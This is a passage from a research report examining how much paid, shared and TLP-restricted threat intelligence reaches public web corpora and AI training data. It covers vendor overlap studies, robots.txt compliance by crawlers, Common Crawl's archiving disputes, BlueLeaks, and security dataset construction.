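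Outsiders can sometimes test a company's stated reason against what it did. Dragos told its customers about TRISIS, but it also told government departments and the electricity ISAC, which a company interested only in sales would have had less reason to do. But its explanation for much the same policy changed. Dragos gave sensational coverage as one reason in 2017 and the risk that others would turn the information into weapons as one in 2022. A survey that sorted companies by stated reason might have classified Dragos differently in those two years.

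## Measurements of open, shared and paid intelligence

Outsiders have trouble checking vendors' explanations for withholding intelligence because they can't see what subscribers receive. A few researchers have obtained paid material and compared it with what anyone can download. Their results give some idea of whether vendors charge for the intelligence that would help an attacker most.

### Inside two paid subscriptions

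Vendors' licenses forbid customers to show paid intelligence to third parties, including researchers. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got around this by having one author work as an intern at an organization that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern analyzed the data on the organization's premises and gave the other authors only aggregate results. In return for access, the team agreed not to name the organization or the vendors, and reported some figures as ranges so that readers couldn't identify them.

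The data ran from 2013 to 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. Each vendor divided its service into 5 to 10 topic areas, such as cybercrime or espionage, and the organization had bought 3 to 5 areas from each vendor. In 2018, a customer of one of the vendors might have received about 100 reports and 2,500 indicators a month.

Some reports analyzed a piece of malware. Others described a group's goals and methods, or warned that attackers were exploiting a particular vulnerability. These vendors' customers could also search an archive of earlier material and ask the vendor's analysts questions, with contracts usually allowing about ten a year. One customer had a vendor's analyst assigned to it half-time.

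No vendor published its prices on its website, so the researchers collected 38 prices from public price lists and quotes. Vendors that produced their own intelligence charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Companies that mainly combined other people's feeds charged $30,000 to $100,000. The price often depended on the customer's size, and one customer had negotiated an asking price down to a tenth. The head of a bank's intelligence team thought two or three feeds at €115,000 to €135,000 each were "not so bad for a bank," though those prices would probably seem high to a small hospital.

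Vendors also typically vet their customers. According to Bouwman and colleagues, they do this to keep the product valuable and exclusive, and to prevent attackers from seeing that they have been detected. A successful ransomware gang could afford a subscription, so the vetting probably does more than the price to keep it out. The researchers did not test how hard it would be for a gang to pass the vetting by using a front company.

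### How researchers compute overlap

If two lists contain mostly the same indicators, a customer who has one gains little by buying the other. Researchers measure this by dividing the number of shared indicators by the length of one list. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, define it this way:

overlap of A with B = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of indicators that appear on both lists, and |A| is the number on list A. If the overlap is 0.2, 80% of list A is new to someone who already has list B.

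The percentage of overlap between two vendors depends on whose list is the denominator. In a five-month sample from 2018, the two vendors in the 2020 study had 44 indicators in common. These made up 13.0% of the first vendor's list and 1.3% of the second's, so the lists contained roughly 340 and 3,400 indicators. A customer of the second vendor who added the first would already have 13% of the new list, compared with 1.3% for a customer who subscribed in the opposite order.

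Two vendors could have different lists because they watch different attackers. To rule this out, Bouwman and colleagues also ran the comparison using only indicators that the vendors had linked to the same groups. Vendors invent their own names for groups, so the team translated them with a public list maintained by the security researcher Florian Roth. The team could match about 30% of all the indicators to a group this way.

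Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the groups. For the average group, only 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes in the vendors' combined lists came from both vendors. The highest overlap for any group was 21.0%, for IP addresses. Mistakes in Roth's list could make the overlap look smaller than it was, but they would have to be very common to explain figures this low.

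When both vendors had an indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first. The attacker may have abandoned the server by then.

The team then compared the vendors with four free feeds. To make matches more likely, it chose feeds that other free lists often copy and compared one month of free data with five months of paid data. Even so, less than 1% of either vendor's indicators appeared in any free feed. Of 187,996 free indicators, 3 were on the first vendor's list and 10 on the second's.

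The free data consisted only of IP addresses, so the comparison provides little evidence of how many of the domains and file hashes in paid reports are also available for free.

### Why low overlap doesn't measure secrecy

Free feeds often have little in common with one another, so the small overlap between free and paid feeds doesn't by itself show that the paywall hides 99% of what vendors know. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes from public lists, a commercial aggregator and a closed exchange run by Facebook. Most indicators appeared in only one feed. They ran the analysis in two periods, two years apart, and got much the same result.

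The feeds also differed in size. Among those that list computers scanning the internet for weaknesses, one contained 361,004 addresses and another 1,572. Li and colleagues think different monitoring systems catch different attacks. For example, a company that runs decoy servers will mostly see automated scanning, while one that investigates break-ins at ministries will see the servers that spies use.

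Other paid vendors show the same pattern. For the master's thesis *Looking under the Streetlights*, Egbers (2021), a co-author of the 2020 study, examined reports from five vendors. None had more than 7% of its indicators in common with the others. Egbers suggests that either each vendor misses much of what is happening or the lists contain many false alarms.

An indicator can therefore be missing from the free feeds because a vendor charges for it, or because nobody who runs a free feed saw the attack. The overlap figures can't distinguish between these cases, but they show that a customer with every free and paid feed would probably still miss a great deal.

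### What vendors give away

In their finding most relevant to training data, Bouwman and colleagues briefly note that most vendors publish a small fraction of their reports as marketing. These are the same reports that customers receive, but without the attached sets of indicators. The free version therefore explains how the attackers worked but doesn't list their servers and files.

The four reasons for restriction would lead a vendor to hold back different things.

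| Reason for the paywall | What the vendor would hold back | Does the free version fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Detailed explanations of methods | No, because it includes the text |
| Loss of detection | Indicators that attackers still use | Yes |
| Commercial value | Whatever customers will pay for | Yes, because customers load indicators into their security tools |
| Harm to the victim or source | Names and identifying details | Unclear, because a vendor might remove these from both versions |

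Bouwman and colleagues describe vendors that publish explanations of attacks and keep the server addresses for paying customers. In the invented hospital case, the vendor's marketing report would contain the trick for erasing backups, and only subscribers would get the address of the gang's server. A vendor that was mainly worried about teaching people to attack would instead publish the addresses and keep the explanations for vetted customers.

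Vendors might still consider the danger when choosing which reports to publish, releasing the harmless ones and keeping the rest for customers. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not compare published reports with unpublished ones. Vendors also sometimes publish a different text from the one customers receive, as Dragos did with its two reports on CRASHOVERRIDE. Some free reports do include indicators, such as a 2018 report by Trend Micro.

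Loss of detection is harder to distinguish from commercial value, because both are reasons to keep indicators private. Vendors vet their customers, which suggests that they care about detection, since a company interested only in sales would have less reason to turn away a buyer. But loss of detection stops being a reason once an attacker has abandoned a server, and vendors still keep years of old material in archives that subscribers pay to search. That looks more like a commercial decision. None of these studies tested this by checking how many indicators from, say, 2015 eventually appeared in a free report.

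The paywall keeps a lot of text off the web because vendors publish so few of their reports. If the two vendors had published one report in twenty, a crawler could have collected about 365 of the 7,308. But a language model could still have learned some of what was in the other 6,943 from public sources, because paid reports often draw on public research. Some include screenshots of the tweets that first described an attack. According to Bouwman and colleagues, paid reports add a fuller account of the context, implications and possible countermeasures. Much of that would help a defender more than an attacker.

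### What buyers pay for

The 2020 study also included interviews with 14 security professionals whose organizations bought threat intelligence. Eleven were in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Nearly all used the intelligence to detect attacks on their networks. They also used it to decide which alarms to investigate first, to advise managers and to train staff. Only three mentioned price when they discussed what made a source valuable.

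All 14 customers valued context, meaning an explanation of what a threat is and why it matters to their organization. Most also wanted intelligence they could load into their tools without setting off many false alarms. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "a negative value" because his team wasted time on its alarms. Customers often preferred short, carefully selected lists for this reason, and they seemed much less worried that a short list would miss attacks.

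The researchers sorted the answers into 16 properties that made intelligence valuable, none of which concerned keeping it from attackers. This is weak evidence about customers' views, because the interviewers asked about each source's strengths and weaknesses, not about secrecy. Still, it suggests that customers would pay for a well-written analysis even if its contents were harmless.

Customers don't seem to judge paid reports by their indicators. Egbers collected 623 ratings of these reports from between 50 and 100 users, and two-thirds of the ratings were the full five stars. The ratings had no consistent relationship with anything the thesis measured, including how early a vendor published its indicators and how many were unique. The value of a report may therefore lie mostly in its text. If so, vendors have a commercial reason to keep most of that text private, whether or not it is dangerous.

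The interviews also contain a little evidence about shared intelligence. The head of an oil and gas company's intelligence team said that companies in the sector often warned one another before the paid vendors did. A bank analyst said that colleagues at other banks had limited time and usually sent a few indicators or a short note. If these remarks are typical, members of sharing groups learn of attacks early but receive less explanation, and a model would learn less from one of their leaked messages than from a vendor's report. An ISAC's finished alerts may be more detailed, but none of these studies measured them.

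### A free list during the pandemic

In March 2020, volunteers set up the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share intelligence about criminals and governments exploiting the pandemic. It had more than 4,000 members within three months, and anyone could download its list of malicious domains. Sharing groups usually require contributions from members and keep the results private, so the coalition was an unusual chance to see what companies would give away when they set competition aside.

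Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, checked whether anyone had already acted against each domain when the coalition listed it, for example by suspending it or flagging it in Google's browser warnings. Someone had already acted against 58.4% of all listed domains, but only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. The coalition was therefore most useful on the pandemic, the subject it was founded to cover.

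Very little of the coalition's list concerned the pandemic. Of the 46,832 domains that appeared on it by July 2020, only 1,229 (2.6%) contained a word related to the pandemic, while 2.8% contained the word "whatsapp". The main cause was the coalition's checking process, which normally accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal already flagged it as malicious. This excluded most new discoveries. Just 5.14% of the domains that volunteers submitted through the coalition's main sharing platform reached the list. Ten people made 90% of the submissions on that platform.

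Most of the list came from security companies, including some that asked to remain anonymous. Their generosity suggests that commercial value is one reason such indicators normally aren't free. But they gave up little by sharing domains that many scanners had already flagged. Customers wouldn't have paid much for them, and the attackers could have looked them up on VirusTotal. The companies might have been less willing to publish the address of a spy agency's server that only they had found.

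The coalition also had private channels for more sensitive data and admitted about 100 volunteers to them after checking their identities. It had nothing to sell, so commercial value can't easily explain why it restricted those channels. Bouwman and colleagues don't say whether the organizers were worried about victims, detection or help to attackers.

### Which victims public reports leave out

If public reports are mostly advertising, vendors have a reason to publish the ones that impress potential customers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay tested this in *A tale of two cybers*, using 629 public reports by vendors and 71 by independent research centers, all from 2009 to 2018. They counted how often the reports covered attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford a vendor's services.

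Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society. Of these, 22 made it their main subject, 30 gave it some analysis and 30 mentioned it in passing. Companies sell commercial spyware to governments for monitoring people's phones and computers. Only eight vendor reports tracked its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society.

Vendors' reports on civil society blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of the 40 cases where they blamed a government. The independent centers also reported on attacks linked to Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and other governments that were missing from the vendors' reports.

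Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that vendors favor reports with a prominent victim, a notorious attacker and a new technique. One vendor's researcher told them that a public report needs "something unique," such as a previously unknown vulnerability or an unusual tactic. A new technique makes a better advertisement than a familiar one, but attackers can also learn more from it, so a vendor trying to limit harm would favor almost the opposite kind of report. The danger may be smaller if a patch is available by publication, and some new techniques are too difficult for most readers to copy.

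This selection left out, for example, a phishing operation against Tibetan activists. From January 2016 to July 2017, somebody sent them simple messages to try to steal their email passwords. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated in a report that the operation had cost about $1,000. No vendor published anything about the operation. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, the company Recorded Future published a study of a later campaign by the same attacker, who was by then using more sophisticated methods.

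The evidence for deliberate selection is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The criteria come from published statements, earlier research and an interview with a single researcher. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which investigates the attacks that vendors neglect, so the authors have some interest in the result. Public reports alone can't show whether vendors failed to investigate these attacks or reported them only to customers.

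In the 2020 study of paid intelligence, civil society was the third most common target in the two vendors' paid reports, after government and military bodies and financial services. Bouwman and colleagues found this surprising, because civil society organizations can't usually pay for the reports. The ranking may mean that vendors study attacks on activists, include them in paid reports for governments and banks, and leave them out of their advertising.

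The two results may also be closer than they look, because third place among 16 sectors could still be a share close to 13%. Bouwman and colleagues counted the labels that vendors attached to their own reports, and they included international organizations in civil society, while Maschmeyer and colleagues judged what each report discussed. The studies also covered different sets of vendors. To find out how much a company leaves out of its public reports, someone would have to apply one definition to both its paid and public reports.

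At least one public report did contain a trace of such an attack. In 2018, Trend Micro reported that a group called Tropic Trooper focused on government, healthcare, transportation and high-tech industries. The report's indicators included a domain with "tibetnews" in its name, but the text didn't discuss what that implied, so an analyst who read only the text would have missed the group's interest in Tibetans.

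Companies may reasonably think that filling this gap isn't their job. Zeltser, a practitioner, said in Cybersecurity Dive that companies sometimes have to focus on their core mission, and that people who find the coverage insufficient should look to taxpayer-funded organizations. Maschmeyer and colleagues doubt that governments can fill the gap, because state security agencies are the main threat to many of these victims.

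A model trained on public reports would read a great deal about elaborate operations by a few famous groups and much less about cheap phishing against activists. This gap would not make it much less capable of phishing, since many other sources explain the technique. But the model might underestimate the risk to an activist who asked it for advice.

### Measuring text instead of indicators

Most of these researchers counted indicators, because a program can match two IP addresses exactly. But a language model learns mainly from prose, and two reports with no indicators in common can explain the same technique, so an indicator overlap below 1% doesn't mean that 99% of the useful explanation is private.

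Studies still usually measure indicators. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues ask how much delay each vendor adds as indicators pass from one company to another, and whether reports on crowdsourced platforms are independent. The answers would help a defender choose a feed, but would not help a developer find out what a model learns from a public corpus.

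In *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) collected 9,728 public summaries of talks and papers from ten security conferences held between 2014 and 2022. They used a language model to classify the summaries as offensive, defensive or neutral. Its classifications matched those of human readers for 92.4% of a sample of 264.

Defensive talks outnumbered offensive ones at every conference except DEF CON, where 64% were offensive. At two conferences on cyber insurance, only 1% of talks were offensive. The researchers also matched the offensive talks to the tactics in the ATT&CK catalog. Many covered avoiding detection or exploring a network after breaking in, and few covered how attackers acquire their tools. These matches are less reliable, because the study's two automated methods agreed on only 67% of them.

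Much public writing about attacks therefore comes from researchers who want an audience and never put their work behind a paywall. A crawler could still collect this material even if every vendor stopped publishing. But Walter and colleagues classified talks by subject, not by how much they would help an attacker. A summary can announce a new attack without explaining how to carry it out, and a talk they classed as defensive might describe an attack in detail before showing how to stop it.

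A researcher with access like the intern's could measure the hazard more directly. They could take a few hundred paid reports and remove the vendors' names and any sign of which ones had been published. Experts could then grade how much each report would help an attacker, given what was already public when the vendor wrote it. If the unpublished reports scored much higher, the paywall would be keeping dangerous text out of public corpora, whatever the vendors' motives. The vendors' licenses would make this study difficult, and the graders would have to work on the customer's premises, as the intern did.

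## Whether web crawlers obey restrictions

A vendor's paywall or an ISAC's membership rules keep a report out of a public corpus only if crawlers can't get past them or crawler operators choose not to try. A crawler may encounter a robots.txt file, then a login or payment page, and finally a TLP label in the report's text. Only a login reliably stops a crawler whose operator doesn't want to comply.

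### From robots.txt to the text

Before fetching a page such as a malware report on a security vendor's website, a crawler that follows the usual convention requests the site's robots.txt file, which contains rules addressed to crawlers by name. The site's owner can ask CCBot to stay away with two lines, one giving its name and the other disallowing every page on the site. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archive is the main source of web text for training AI models. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot, so an owner who objects to both has to name both or disallow all crawlers, which would also keep search engines away.

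A robots.txt file is only a request, so the server will still send a report to a crawler that ignores it, as it would to any other visitor. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access to websites, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that now has to serve as a licensing system. The file is also public, so listing a folder of incident reports in it shows attackers where the folder is.

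The crawler then requests the report, and the server can send the text, an error or a login page. A crawler that requested one of FS-ISAC's alerts would get only the login page. Paywalls are often weaker than logins. Some sites send the full text to everyone and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from people who haven't paid. A crawler that doesn't run the script gets the whole text.

A crawler can't read a TLP label until it has downloaded the text, so the label can't prevent collection, although a program could discard the text afterward.

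Common Crawl's published rules don't include a check for TLP labels. Skrenta (2025), the organization's executive director, explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that the crawler doesn't log in to websites and honors robots.txt, and that the organization complies with good-faith removal requests. He did not mention handling labels. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed the signals that websites use to opt out of AI training, including robots.txt rules, page tags and written statements. TLP labels were not among them. Some private crawlers may act on labels without disclosing it, but their operators would first have to make exceptions for pages that only explain the labels, such as FIRST's own standard.

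A label might still have legal effect in the European Union. EU law lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means. Lawenda reports that courts disagree on whether a statement in ordinary language is enough. One Hamburg court suggested that it might be, a higher court there called the question disputed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not ruled by October 2026. TLP:AMBER alone would be a weak reservation because it limits sharing between people and doesn't mention data mining. A note reading "not for training AI models" would be clearer. The exception may not cover a leaked report at all, because the developer may not have had lawful access to it.

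### How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Whether a crawler obeys restrictions depends on its purpose. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk for a corpus, while page fetchers load a particular page when someone asks a chatbot about it.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues found that seven crawlers obeyed robots.txt, including CCBot, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but that Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Of 23 crawlers working for third-party AI assistants, 20 never requested the file, so they could not have followed it.

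Other studies have found that some scrapers ignore robots.txt and others follow only some of its rules, according to *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026). In one experiment, researchers varied the rules and used web logs to follow 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This is a problem for a vendor that wants to close its whole site to AI companies, because a complete ban is the strictest rule.

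The most frequent measurements come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access and so has an interest in showing that robots.txt fails. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier figure of 3.3%. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* cited TollBit figures for the end of that year of about 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users.

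Part of this increase could come from a change in the mix of bots. TechRadar also reported that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while traffic from bots that retrieve pages for chatbots' answers rose by around 33%. If the two kinds had started with equal traffic, and training crawlers bypassed the file in 4% of requests and retrieval bots in 22%, the overall rate would have started at 13%. The change in traffic alone would have raised it to 15%, well short of 30%. The rest of the increase might come from bots behaving worse, or from more sites adding bans while the bots behaved as before.

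TollBit's figure for the first half of 2026 is lower, but it covers page-fetching agents and leaves out training crawlers. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* reported that roughly 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. Operators have different policies on whether robots.txt applies when a user has asked for the page, so some of these visits broke the site's rule but complied with the operator's policy.

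All these measurements are better at catching bots that identify themselves. Digiday noted that many scrapers look just like human visitors, and a site can't address a rule to a crawler whose name it doesn't know.

The results on named training crawlers matter most for a public corpus, and they are fairly encouraging. A vendor that disallows CCBot can expect Common Crawl not to crawl its site, but this doesn't protect copies of its report on other sites. Page fetchers comply less, and they can give a model the report directly. Trend Micro's researchers did much the same by hand when they gave a model the Earth Alux report and asked it for code.

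### Who asks crawlers to stay away

Few websites opt out of AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Many of these sites' owners had probably never thought about opting out. Shoptet, an online shop platform, switches on an opt-out unless the shop changes the setting, and its template accounted for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list. Settings that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, compared with at most 2.1% for settings that owners had to switch on. An ISAC's robots.txt file may likewise reflect a choice by the company that built its website.

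Popular sites opted out much more often, including 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular. Lawenda did not report separate figures for ISACs or security vendors, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how often their sites opt out.

Anyone can read an organization's crawler rules by adding "/robots.txt" to its web address. The relevant entries are rules that name CCBot or GPTBot, and any line beginning "Content-Signal", a format that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. The result needs a date because defaults change quickly. In a sample of 25 Shoptet shops, the opt-out line appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026.

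The result would matter more for vendors than for ISACs. ISACs keep their alerts behind a login regardless of robots.txt, while vendors publish free reports that explain how attacks work. But those reports are advertising, so vendors want people to find them, including through chatbots. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare describes a small site's choice as allowing AI training or becoming harder to find. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to leave their most instructive public text open to crawlers.

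### Paywalled articles in Common Crawl

*The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, The Atlantic, November 2025) reported that Common Crawl's archive contained paywalled news articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* put the number of articles from major news organizations in the millions and listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that could train on them.

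Skrenta replied on 4 November, the day the investigation came out. He denied that Common Crawl goes behind paywalls or uses any method designed to evade access restrictions.

Both accounts could be accurate. If a newspaper's server sends the full article to everyone and a script then hides it, a crawler can collect the article without logging in or bypassing any access control. The dispute is then about whether the article was ever behind a paywall. A threat intelligence vendor that protected its reports this way would be sending them to every crawler that requested them. To keep them private, the vendor would need its server to check for a subscription before sending the text.

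The other dispute was over whether Common Crawl had deleted New York Times articles. The newspaper asked for their removal in July 2023, and in November a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Reisner's investigation found many of the articles still in the archives. The spokesperson then said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them.

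Skrenta said that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. An empty search result therefore doesn't prove that the archive contains no copies. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner accusing the organization of masking what its archives contain. Skrenta called the practice standard in large-scale web archiving. Researchers have good reason to want archives that don't change, but a publisher that finds nothing in a search could easily conclude that its articles are gone.

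Suppose somebody posts an ISAC's AMBER alert on a forum in February, CCBot collects it, and the ISAC persuades the forum to delete the post in March. Common Crawl can skip that address in later crawls, but the alert remains in the February archive and in every copy that developers have already downloaded.

Common Crawl's executive director told Reisner that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. That argument has some force against a newspaper whose own server sent out the articles, but it doesn't apply to a bank whose confidential report somebody else posted.

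### A standard for AI preferences

The IETF's working group on AI preferences wants to give websites one standard way to state what AI developers may do with their pages. The 19 August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses, AI training and search, and a site can allow or disallow each. If a site leaves one out, its preference for that use is unknown, and the draft doesn't set a default. An ISAC could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to let people find its public warnings while asking developers not to train on them.

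The training category covers only models that generate content, so a security company could respect the ISAC's preference and still use the page to train a program that only classifies emails as phishing or harmless.

The draft handles copied documents less well. Keller and Thomson point out that a crawler can tell that a preference in robots.txt came from the server, but not whose preference it is. If somebody reposts a bank's TLP:AMBER alert on a site that allows training, a crawler will read the site's preference, not the bank's. When a crawler receives conflicting preferences about a page, the more restrictive one normally applies, but this would help the bank only if it could attach its preference to the text itself. A TLP label travels with the text, but the draft has no category for it. The IETF could add one in a later standard.

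The IETF postponed the deadline for this work from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 the group had removed disputed terms about search and AI output from the drafts, according to notes of an IETF meeting. The August draft still carries notices that its two central sections lack consensus.

Even a finished standard would depend on developers choosing to follow it. The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training, and Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism." The standard would mainly help developers who already want to comply, by giving them one format to interpret instead of many. For example, a program written only for the IETF's format would not understand Cloudflare's line, `ai-train=no`.

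### How documents with each label reach the web

Some marked documents on open websites were published with permission. Many public reports are labeled CLEAR or WHITE, and others keep a restrictive marking after an authorized release, as the 1998 presidential directive did. The rest leak because a recipient reposts them, stores them carelessly or suffers a break-in.

| Label | Official release | Reposting | Careless hosting | Theft |
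|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | The source publishes it | Anyone may copy it, subject to copyright | No breach | Nothing to steal |
| GREEN | The source relabels it CLEAR | A member puts it on a blog or social media | A mailing list's archive is open to the web | An intruder copies it from one of many recipients |
| AMBER | The source relabels it, perhaps after an investigation ends | An employee or client pastes part of it into a forum | A company stores it in a web folder with no login | An intruder breaks into a recipient or its web host |
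| RED | The source agrees to release it or writes a public version | One of the few recipients leaks it | A participant saves meeting notes in a public folder | An intruder reads a recipient's email |

Some organizations plan for reposting. *Data Handling Protocol (TLP 2.0)* (2026), a public template for security teams, rates posting an AMBER document publicly as a high-severity violation and posting a GREEN document on social media as medium severity. The response to the AMBER violation includes removing the document, filing an incident report and training staff.

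GREEN documents are probably the most likely to leak onto the web, however, because so many people have them. If each recipient independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a document there in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 0.05% for a RED document with 5 recipients, 0.5% for an AMBER document with 50, and 39% for a GREEN document with 5,000. Recipients may be more careful with RED documents, which would widen the gap.

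The invented hospital might well label its detailed account of the backup trick GREEN. The text most useful to another gang would then be the least protected of anything the hospital withheld from the public.

### BlueLeaks

On 19 June 2020, the activist group Distributed Denial of Secrets published BlueLeaks, a collection of nearly 270 gigabytes of files from US police departments and fusion centers. Fusion centers are state-run offices that pass public safety information between police, federal agencies and private companies, so their work overlaps with that of ISACs. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), the collection included police and FBI reports, bulletins and guides. The group said the files covered ten years, but the fusion centers' national association found some dating back to August 1996.

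The association concluded that the files had probably come from Netsential, a Houston web company that many of the agencies used. Netsential told the association that an intruder had likely taken over one customer's account and uploaded malicious content, which exposed other customers' data. A fusion center's bulletins could therefore have leaked through another customer's account even if the center had followed every sharing rule.

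Most of the reported dangers concerned victims and sources. The files contained names, phone numbers, bank account numbers and pictures of suspects. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, feared for informants and undercover police. He also expected criminal groups to search the files for their own names to learn whether the police were watching them. The association warned that attackers might use the data against fusion centers and their staff. The data would help attackers against those particular targets but wouldn't give them a new technique. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report how many files carried TLP labels or explained cyberattacks.

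Twitter banned the activists' account and German authorities seized a server that had hosted the collection, but by then people could download the files through BitTorrent and other websites.

An ordinary web crawl would probably have missed most of the collection, because crawlers don't normally join file-sharing networks or type words into a search box. Individual documents could still enter a public corpus if journalists or activists posted them as ordinary web pages. A developer could also download the entire collection, and a robots.txt file on the fusion centers' own websites would not apply to that download.

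### How to count marked documents in a corpus

A researcher could estimate how many restricted documents a public corpus contains by searching for the labels, reading a sample of the matches and scaling up. The figures below are invented to show the method.

The researcher would search for TLP:RED, TLP:AMBER and TLP:GREEN. A separate search for TLP:AMBER+STRICT would count the same documents twice, because that label begins with TLP:AMBER. The researcher can leave out documents labeled only CLEAR or WHITE, since their sources allowed anyone to read them. Suppose 40,000 documents remain after exact duplicates are removed.

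Many of these would be false matches. *Commands to show TLP 2.0 (Traffic Light Protocol)* (Starke, 2025) is a four-page manual for a package that prints the labels in LaTeX, a typesetting system. It lists every label, so it would match all three searches although nothing in it is confidential. Multiple servers also host copies of LaTeX manuals, so removing duplicates matters.

A search for "TLP:RED" can also miss a real document written with the package. An author types `\tlp{red}` to print the label, and the software adds "TLP:" when it produces the finished document, so the search would find the label in the PDF but not in the author's source file.

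A simple rule could discard any text that contains every label. This would remove Starke's manual, but also a genuine AMBER report with an appendix explaining the protocol. *Data Handling Protocol (TLP 2.0)* contains a more misleading false match, a set of sample email subject lines. One labels the forensic results of a numbered incident RED, which looks real to anyone who sees only that line. The researcher therefore has to read matches in context, and does so by sorting a random sample of 500.

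| Type of document | Number in the sample | Estimate for all 40,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, policies and articles explaining TLP | 285 | 22,800 |
| Software manuals and code | 95 | 7,600 |
| Templates and training exercises | 50 | 4,000 |
| Texts that only mention a restricted document | 40 | 3,200 |
| Marked documents | 30 | 2,400 |

The 30 marked documents are 6% of the sample, and 6% of 40,000 is 2,400. The 95% confidence interval is about 1,700 to 3,400.

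The researcher also has to look for marked documents that the search missed. Some authors write "TLP: AMBER" with a space, as the template does, although FIRST's standard forbids it. A looser search for any color near the letters "TLP" might find another 60,000 documents. If 3 of 300 chosen at random were marked, that would add about 600 to the estimate, though the true number of missed documents could be from 200 to 1,700.

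Neither search can find a document that the corpus lacks or contains only in part. Common Crawl cut files off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and now cuts them off at 5 MiB, according to an erratum below Skrenta's post. A PDF that has been cut off may be unreadable, because the index that software needs to open it is normally at the end. Common Crawl also lacks pages from sites that block CCBot. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, this made opt-outs look about a third less common than they were. A count based on Common Crawl would also miss marked documents on those sites, even if another company's crawler had collected them.

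A developer concerned about attacks would need to know more than the total, so the reader should also record whether each of the 30 marked documents came from the source's own website, which suggests an authorized release, and how much it would help an attacker. The reader should not copy the contents, and should tell the source about any apparent leak. If 4 of the 30 explained an attack method in detail, the estimate would be 320 such documents in the corpus, with a range from about 125 to 815. Reading more of the matches that contain only one label would narrow that range fastest, because genuine marked documents should be more common among them.

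## What training datasets take in and filter out

People who build datasets for security models usually want more text about attacks. They collect threat reports, vulnerability records and hacking tutorials, then discard whatever is off topic, unreadable or repeated. The published descriptions of their methods don't include a step for detecting TLP labels. Developers of general-purpose models sometimes remove dangerous text before training, but they have said much more about biology than about cyberattacks.

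### What goes into a security dataset

*Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that Trend Micro released for training security models. Its curated part contains about 191 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Just over half come from short vulnerability records and about a third from security companies' websites. Blogs, news, books, Wikipedia and the ATT&CK catalog supply most of the rest.

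Trend Micro's analysts also added notes on malware and attackers, gathered from public sources, decoy servers, underground forums and platforms for sharing threat intelligence. Restricted material would be most likely to enter through the forums and platforms. Some platforms attach TLP labels that software can read, but Yu and colleagues don't mention checking these labels. The 11,317 entries classed as reports average 83 tokens, or about 60 words, so they are probably summaries. A text that short could name a victim but would rarely have room to describe the steps of an attack.

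The team then searched FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's archive, for similar pages. It trained a classifier to score how closely each page resembled the curated text. Removing near-duplicates cut the selected pages from 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion.

Further training on these web pages alone raised a model's combined score on seven security tests by 11.5%, compared with 2.1% for the curated text alone and 15.9% for both together. There was about 13 times as much web text, so the larger gain doesn't mean that each page was more useful. But it does suggest that a model can learn a good deal about security from pages that any general web corpus already contains. The tests covered knowledge and analysis, not the ability to carry out an attack.

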